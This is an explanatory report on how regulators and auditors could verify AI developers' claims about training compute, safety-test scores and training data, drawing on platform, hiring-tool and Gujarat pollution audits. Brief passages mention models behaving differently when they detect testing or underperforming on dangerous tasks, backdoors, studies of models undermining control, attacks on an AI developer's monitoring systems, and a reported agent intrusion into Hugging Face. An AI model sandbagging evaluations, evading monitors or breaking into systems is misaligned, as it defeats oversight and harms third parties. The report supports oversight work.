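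Small gaps in what a developer publishes can make a model's training compute hard to estimate. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one chip for a week, but not how precisely the chip stored numbers, which affects its speed. Epoch says this omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If Epoch estimated Ashdown's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the ranges would be:

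| Epoch's label | Range | For an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Settles the EU's 10^25? | Settles the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 | No | No |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 | No | No |

Epoch cites its GPT-4 estimate as a typical speculative one because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The ranges are cautious, and a particular estimate may be much more accurate than its label suggests. Still, an outsider who accused a company of failing to file would need stronger evidence than such an estimate, unless it was far above the threshold.

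Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores by plotting scores against compute for models whose compute it knows and finding where the new model would fall. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but it overestimates compute for companies that train more efficiently, because their models score higher for the same compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using it for spot checks on models that providers report as clearly below the threshold.

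### Cloud, chip and power records

A regulator with access to a company's records could run a better check by asking for the inputs to both formulas and comparing the results. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under the AI Act and suggest treating results that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

However, a dishonest company could choose false figures that make both answers match. Suppose Ashdown wants its reported compute to fall below 10^25 FLOP. It reports 3.75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and 13 days of training instead of 52. Both formulas now give 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraud, so the regulator needs records from someone else.

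If Ashdown rented its chips, the cloud company's bills would show 52 days of use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute with the hardware formula and report it twice a year to accredited auditors or the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The proposal concerns export restrictions, but the same records could be used to check a compute figure in a required report.

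Cloud records have gaps too. They give only an upper limit on training compute, because Ashdown might have used some of the rented time for other work. Ashdown could also split its training between several cloud companies, which is why the proposal calls for them to share information. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside supplier to ask. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would often depend on another country's help.

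Electricity use provides another check on reported compute. Epoch estimates a training cluster's peak power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, then adding allowances for the servers and for cooling. With 20,000 chips of 700 watts each, Ashdown's cluster would draw about 27.5 megawatts. It would use as much as 34 gigawatt-hours over 52 days, but less than 9 over the 13 days Ashdown reported. Meter readings from the electricity company would be a better test than the energy figure in a provider's EU documentation, which comes from the provider itself.

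When Epoch AI knows a cluster's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the computing speed from that capacity and the efficiency of the chips the owner most likely uses.

Total power use doesn't show what the chips were calculating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a climate simulation or financial model can look much like AI training on a power meter. More detailed measurements may help. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to a single Nvidia chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, such as running a finished model. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, even when he disguised the training in five ways.

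This result is promising, but the test was small. The model had 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it. He also found that an operator could stop the detector from working by secretly running training while the verifier recorded the permitted work. The sensor only identifies the kind of work a chip does, so a regulator would still need the running time and utilisation to calculate compute.

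### Proofs that a training run happened as reported

A developer could instead prove that it carried out the training it described. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea, partly to help companies prove that a stolen model was theirs. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, along with the data it used between them. A verifier then picks a checkpoint, repeats the training that followed it and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

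*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adapted this for regulators. The developer would hand over a "training transcript" containing the data, code and checkpoints. Checking it could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

The early proofs could be forged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes studies from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers produced false proofs with less computation than the full training required. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* includes defences against every attack already published. But researchers had tested those defences in only a few experiments, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One defence, which requires the developer to process its data in a random order, also doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement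 learning.

Repeating a stretch of training also may not reproduce the original result, even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. If a computer keeps only two significant digits, adding 4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 4 still gives 100. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 100 plus 8 rounds to 110. Different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes out as 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. These differences build up over a long training run, so a verifier has to decide whether a mismatch comes from rounding or fraud.

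Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the ambiguity with software that makes every kind of chip calculate in the same order and round in the same way. They work at Gensyn, which develops such software, and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Gensyn also published all the training data and code. Most commercial developers would refuse to do that, but they could give the same material to an auditor in confidence.

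*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reveals less to the verifier. It records a short mathematical fingerprint of the model at every training step, then repeats a random sample of steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. It relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the software that signs the records.

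Random sampling catches large frauds more easily than small ones. If a verifier repeats each step with a probability of 1%, a developer that forges 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one that forges a single step has a 99% chance. Small frauds can matter because a few pieces of data may be enough to plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Liu and Sharma designed their fingerprint to expose small forgeries, so that a developer that cheats must either change many of the model's numbers or leave a trace.

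None of these tests can yet settle a dispute about a frontier model. Ashdown's model has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest one that Liu and Sharma tested. A proof of one run also can't rule out a second run that the developer never mentioned.

### Why a repeated safety test can give a different score

An outsider who repeated Larkfield's hacking test might get the reported score of 11 out of 60, the 34 that the released model scores when given more time, or a quite different result, even if no one had lied.

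Some of the difference is due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If Larkfield's model had the same chance of completing every exercise, its score would typically vary by about three exercises from one run to the next. A repeat score of 14 would be consistent with the reported 11, but chance couldn't plausibly explain a score of 34.

The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. A model with an 18% chance of completing an exercise on one try has about a 63% chance of completing it at least once in five independent tries. Larkfield could report 11 out of 60 for single attempts, or about 38 for the best of five. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model would fail some exercises however many times it tried.

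The result also depends on the instructions testers write and the tools they give the model, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Drawing out a model's full ability, called *elicitation*, takes time and skill. A developer that wants a low hacking score may put less effort into this than an attacker would.

The model may also have changed, because developers often keep training it between the main safety tests and release, or add safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards on, a low score may only show that the model refused.

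Finally, a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. It might follow rules more carefully than it would with a real customer, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task. Repeating the developer's test exactly wouldn't reveal this, because the repeat would contain the same signs. An evaluator therefore needs to test the model under the developer's conditions to see whether the developer reported the score accurately, and under different conditions to see whether the score is misleading.

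A developer's reported score can differ widely from an outside tester's. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had changed the model before release, and the two tests used different editions of the problem set. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software in its own test.

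FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, and a company usually wants a high score on it. On tests of hacking or biological weapons capabilities, a company benefits from a low score, so an outside evaluator would check whether the reported score was too low. The same kinds of difference could still arise on these tests.

### What an outside evaluator needs

To repeat Larkfield's test, an evaluator would need access to the model and enough information to recreate the conditions:

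- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the exercises, and the rules for deciding whether the model had completed one
- the instructions and tools that the testers gave the model
- the limits on time, text and computing power for each attempt
- the number of attempts, and how the testers combined them into a score
- records of each attempt, which would show whether the model failed, refused or ran out of time

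Larkfield couldn't safely publish all of this. Detailed exercises on hacking or biological weapons might help an attacker, and once they are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Larkfield could instead give the exercises to an evaluator in confidence. An outsider with only the system card and ordinary customer access could run a similar test, but a different score wouldn't prove the reported one false.

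Evaluators may also disagree. The Commission expects their methods to be inconsistent at first and says it will take this into account when it enforces the AI Act. If necessary, it will work on a common approach.

A developer that won't share its model could in principle prove a test result cryptographically. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the developer locks in the model with a digital seal. The auditor then chooses the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the test and proves that the sealed model produced the score.

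Liang and colleagues chose this approach because proving the whole training process takes too long. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Their method took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

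The method could confirm a simple safety score, such as how likely a model is to refuse a set of dangerous requests. The result of a hacking exercise would be much harder to prove, because the model may work for an hour, use other software and react to the results. A customer would also need some assurance that the sealed model is the one the developer sells.

### Membership tests and their limits

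Testers use a *membership test* to try to establish whether a developer trained a model on a particular piece of text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that actually appear in a passage, that passage may have been in its training data. The tester compares these probabilities with those for similar passages that the developer can't have used, such as text written after training ended.

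The tester usually needs the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which a company may not share with customers. Even with them, the result can mislead. A model may predict a famous speech easily because thousands of other documents quote it, and it may have learned from a book without being able to reproduce it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that models can store content that users can't extract and can sometimes reproduce passages that weren't in their training data.

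A positive result is weak evidence on its own. In an invented example, a publisher tests 1,000 of its books, 50 of which Larkfield used as training data. The test correctly flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 40 books that were in the training data and about 48 that weren't, so more than half of its positive results are wrong.

A summary of training data may list material the developer didn't use, or it may be incomplete. Membership tests can help detect both problems, but only for material the tester thinks to check. If Larkfield omitted a collection of private forum posts, nobody would test for them unless they already suspected Larkfield had used them.

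Many items in a summary, such as whether the developer licensed its data and when it collected the data, leave no trace in the model. Training on a licensed copy of a book produces the same model as training on a pirated copy with identical text. Shen and colleagues compared what readers want to learn from data disclosures with the least a developer would have to reveal and the ways to check it. The table shows some of their findings.

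| What a reader wants to know | Least the developer must reveal | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | A description of the data and how the developer collected them | A regulator may need the data, or complaints that the model reveals personal information |
| Did the developer use information about me? | Answers to questions about specific items in the data | A person can see whether the model reveals the information, but can't confirm that the developer didn't use it |
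| Did the developer use my copyrighted work? | Answers to questions about specific items in the data | Someone needs the actual training data to confirm the answers |
| Did the developer license its data? | Licensing information | Regulators may have to rely on complaints from owners |
| Did the training data contain the test questions? | Answers to questions about specific items in the data | Someone needs the training data, though the model's test performance may offer clues |
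| Did the developer pay its data workers fairly? | Information about the workers | Consumers currently can't |

Three of these questions depend on whether a specific item is in the data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to tell people who ask. An author who reads Larkfield's AB 2013 page might learn that its data include copyrighted books, but not whether hers are among them.

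An auditor with access to company records could check much more, by comparing the summary with invoices, licences, download logs and the code that Larkfield used to filter its data. Provided that the developer recorded the run from the start, Liu and Sharma's system could also show whether a particular document was in the training data, but not whether the developer had permission to use it.

Developers also have a reason to keep their summaries vague. Shen and colleagues point out that a detailed summary could help copyright owners sue, while breaking AB 2013 may lead to a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law.

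## What audits of technology companies have found

None of the five laws had led to a compulsory audit of an AI developer by the end of November 2026. The closest large body of evidence comes from the yearly audits of social networks, search engines and online shops required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Auditors found failings at 18 of the first 19 services, although they worked mostly from the companies' own records. Outside reviewers have looked more closely at a few AI developers, but only with the developers' agreement and with restrictions on what the reviewers could see or publish.

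### Online platforms in the EU

The DSA's audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. These services must publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including how many items they restricted and how they use automated systems. All but the search engines must also send an explanation of each moderation decision to a European Commission database.

Each service hires and pays an auditor to judge whether it met these and its other duties under the Act. The auditor can't have sold the service anything other than audits in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't work for the same service for more than ten years in a row.

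*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Three large accounting firms did 17 of the audits. EY had ten clients (the paper counts nine but names ten), Deloitte four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

Most auditors read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples of the published figures with internal data. EU rules bar the companies from interfering with the choice of samples, so the auditors chose some of the evidence themselves. But Zornetta found that most audits relied heavily on the companies' existing processes and documentation, with little independent testing.

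Adding up her results for each service gives 1,305 conclusions about duties that applied:

| Auditor's conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,063 | 81% |
| Partly compliant | 93 | 7% |
| Not compliant | 39 | 3% |
| No verdict because of an EU investigation | 53 | 4% |
| No verdict because the evidence was inconclusive | 57 | 4% |

When auditors reached a verdict, they found a failing about 11% of the time. Booking.com, LinkedIn and Meta had identified some of the problems themselves, so the auditors weren't always contradicting the company. The 11% figure counts minor and major duties equally.

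The auditors found more problems in the public reports on moderation. Of the 19 services, 12 fully met the basic reporting duty, three partly met it and three didn't. LinkedIn's auditor couldn't reach a conclusion.

When Zalando, an online fashion shop, was audited, its auditor applied the company's own counting method to its internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. Booking.com's report gave wrong figures for the orders the company had received from EU governments about unsafe or illegal products. The public could not have found either error just by reading the reports. X's failings were easier to see because the company had left out required items, such as the error rates of its automated systems.

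LinkedIn had no list of the steps and computer systems that produced its published figures, so its auditor couldn't work out how to test them. An auditor would have the same problem with an AI developer that kept no record of its hacking tests, however much access the developer gave afterwards.

The number of inconclusive verdicts may also depend on the auditor. Deloitte's four clients received 55 of the 57, and EY's ten clients received none. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records, or Deloitte may have demanded stronger evidence before giving an opinion. Zornetta's data can't separate these explanations, but she argues that the lack of common methods makes a verdict depend heavily on which firm gives it.

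Auditors also accepted claims that other evidence contradicted. X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms of service, yet the Commission's database contained no explanations from X for automated decisions. X's auditor still found that X had fully met its duty to submit explanations. Zornetta suggests that the auditor checked whether X was sending explanations but didn't compare them with X's report. The same auditor found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, but the Commission preliminarily found that it didn't.

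Comparing two reports from the same company is a cheap test that doesn't require access to its offices. A regulator could likewise compare the system card an AI developer publishes in California with the Model Report it sends to the EU's AI Office.

The audits were difficult partly because auditors had to give "reasonable assurance", which meant positively confirming that information was materially correct. The EU didn't define a material error or set many benchmarks, so companies and auditors often supplied their own. For example, services must submit their explanations "without undue delay". YouTube's own target was four days, which it missed for 14% of its explanations. A company with a two-week target might have passed with the same delays.

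### Hiring tools in New York City

The European Commission designates the services that need a DSA audit, so the public can tell when one is missing. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to obtain a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. But employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence hiring enough for the law to apply.

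For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. These figures come from the law's early months and don't prove that the other employers broke it, since many may have had no such tool or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders face the same uncertainty when an AI developer files no report under SB 53.

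The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An official check can therefore miss most of the possible problems that a second team would find.

### Reviews of AI developers' risk reports

The nonprofit METR has done much of the published auditing of frontier developers. It reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In each report, Anthropic argued that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judged whether the evidence supported that claim.

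METR's clearest disagreement with a developer's evidence came in its May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people tend to judge such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

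METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence available by May, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

The review had some practical effect, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review of the anticipated changes. METR also had better access than an ordinary reader. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it drew on material from its previous review, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the earlier report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied all of this material, so METR was mainly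 testing whether the argument was coherent.

METR's other work has come closer to verification. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose which systems to open, but not the evidence that came from testing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

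Redactions mattered much more in METR's November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of help from AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

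Anthropic removed details of what was driving the acceleration, and METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

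Publication has a real drawback, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It was less clear whether Anthropic had passed a limit it set for itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the study and Anthropic's safety framework, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge that independently.

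### How much assurance a review provides

"Reviewed by an outside expert" can describe anything from reading a draft to months of work inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it means for a reader | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice as of January 2026, with more reliance on information from the company | Yes |
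| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A lower-level audit of Larkfield might confirm its hacking score from the test records. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that Larkfield had run longer tests and hidden the results. No auditor can yet give that kind of assurance about a frontier developer.

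Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and audits to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of an early version of Larkfield's model would then expire if later training made the model better at hacking. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing but are also among the few organisations with practical experience of it.

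Readers can judge the level of an audit only if the auditor explains what it did. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a short standard summary of who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and their type of access to the model.

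### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR helped investigate the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release could not have prevented the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo and others wanted *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's.

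In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

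Anthropic offers less to its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic refused to let an unfavourable review be published, the public would have little way to know the review had been done unless Anthropic or SecureBio disclosed the refusal.

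OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, whose tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them and whether anyone would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines the work of the other two, METR and Goodfire.

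Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out how much OpenAI still controls, and notes OpenAI's own admission that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. The main known terms at both companies are:

| Evaluator | Task | Known limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risk, with six staff | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Reuters |
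| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Study whether models undermine control, with six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons | Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review internal alignment tests for six weeks | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Mother Jones |
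| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Less extensive than METR's proposal | Mother Jones |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | ITPro |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator who could read them might find a failed test that nobody had mentioned in an interview. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage someone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

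OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) seems right to conclude, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the programme is worth having and the partners are credible, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it couldn't check.

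### Auditors, consultants and who pays them

Whether an evaluator is an auditor or a consultant depends more on who hires it, who sees the results and who can hold it responsible for mistakes than on whether it works inside the developer's office.

Goodfire looks closest to a consultant, because it will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models and improve them. OpenAI says it will also publish what Goodfire discovers. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an audit, because it is meant for the public and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. However, METR has no agreed criteria to apply, so another evaluator could ask different questions and reach a different conclusion from the same records.

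Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, so a critical report could harm a partnership that may be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

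Readers have little legal protection if any of these evaluators makes a mistake. A developer can normally sue a consultant or auditor that breaks its contract, but a customer who relied on the findings has no such contract. US investors are better protected when a company sells shares, because federal law lets them sue the accounting firm that certified false accounts in the registration statement. A hospital that bought an AI model after reading a mistaken review would probably struggle to recover its losses from the reviewer.

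Platforms paid for their own DSA audits, which put pressure on the auditors to please them, but the auditors still reported failings at almost every platform. Nobody rechecked all 1,305 of the auditors' conclusions, so it is unknown how many failings they missed or played down.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people who move between the two to wait before working on an audit. They also propose standard contract terms that would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises firms that audit listed companies.

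These rules would address Accenture's position better than METR's. METR is funded by donations, but developers give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. A developer that disliked METR's findings could offer less access next time, even if it had never paid METR a fee. Independent funding would therefore need to come with a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

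Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Researchers have tried one such arrangement with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured how it changed what the auditors reported.

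## Experiments on auditors and on readers

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone rechecked their work. The auditors then reported far fewer false readings, and the factories polluted less. Experiments on readers are less encouraging, because many participants skipped the documents or trusted a company that had left something out.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

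Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year for about a day, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had formal safeguards much like the independence rules that legislators have since written for AI auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take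 all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. They randomly placed 233 in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system relied on *back-checks*, second measurements of something that a company or auditor has already reported. It had four parts:

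1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
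4. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

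Auditors reported many false readings under the old system. They reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have if factories had cut their pollution only as far as the law required.

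| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The last row compares the share of readings that auditors reported as legal with the share that back-checks found legal. The new system reduced the difference between the two shares by about 80%.

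In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these same firms reported more violations at the factories in the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. A register of qualified auditors, like the one California is creating, may therefore do little to make audits more accurate if developers still choose and pay their auditors.

The new system didn't increase the share of factories that submitted audits. About 30% in each group submitted none, often because they claimed that the rules didn't apply to them.

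### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. It was also partly due to a few extremely high readings in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

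The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, gives figures that help explain why. One measure of organic waste in water averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new one. The limit was 30, so a factory could halve this pollution and still far exceed the limit. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, which gave the dirtiest ones the strongest reason to clean up.

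Factories had reason to take the regulator seriously, because in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. A more honest audit of an AI developer would probably have less effect if the developer didn't expect a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. But the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so they couldn't compare those auditors with a randomly chosen group that had the other changes but not the pay.

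They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency win business even when someone checks the readings. Without back-checks, a factory can secretly pay its assigned auditor. If the fee is too low, the auditor may skip the measurements. The Californian and Illinois laws ban payment by result but let the developer choose its auditor. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, which would be closer to the Gujarat design.

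### More inspections had less effect

The same researchers tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting factories more often. They hired recently retired regulator staff to make extra visits to about 480 randomly chosen factories, and compared these factories with a similar number of others. According to their report to the funder, the chosen factories averaged 3.1 inspections a year and the others 1.4.

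The regulator sent the chosen factories more than twice as many citations for violations, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closure. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, suggest that the extra inspections did little because they were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

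Random checks worked on auditors but did little at factories. An auditor who filed many readings had to assume that some would be back-checked, and in the second year inaccurate readings cost the auditor money. Random factory visits usually missed the worst polluters, and even when an inspector found a violation, a serious penalty still required several more steps.

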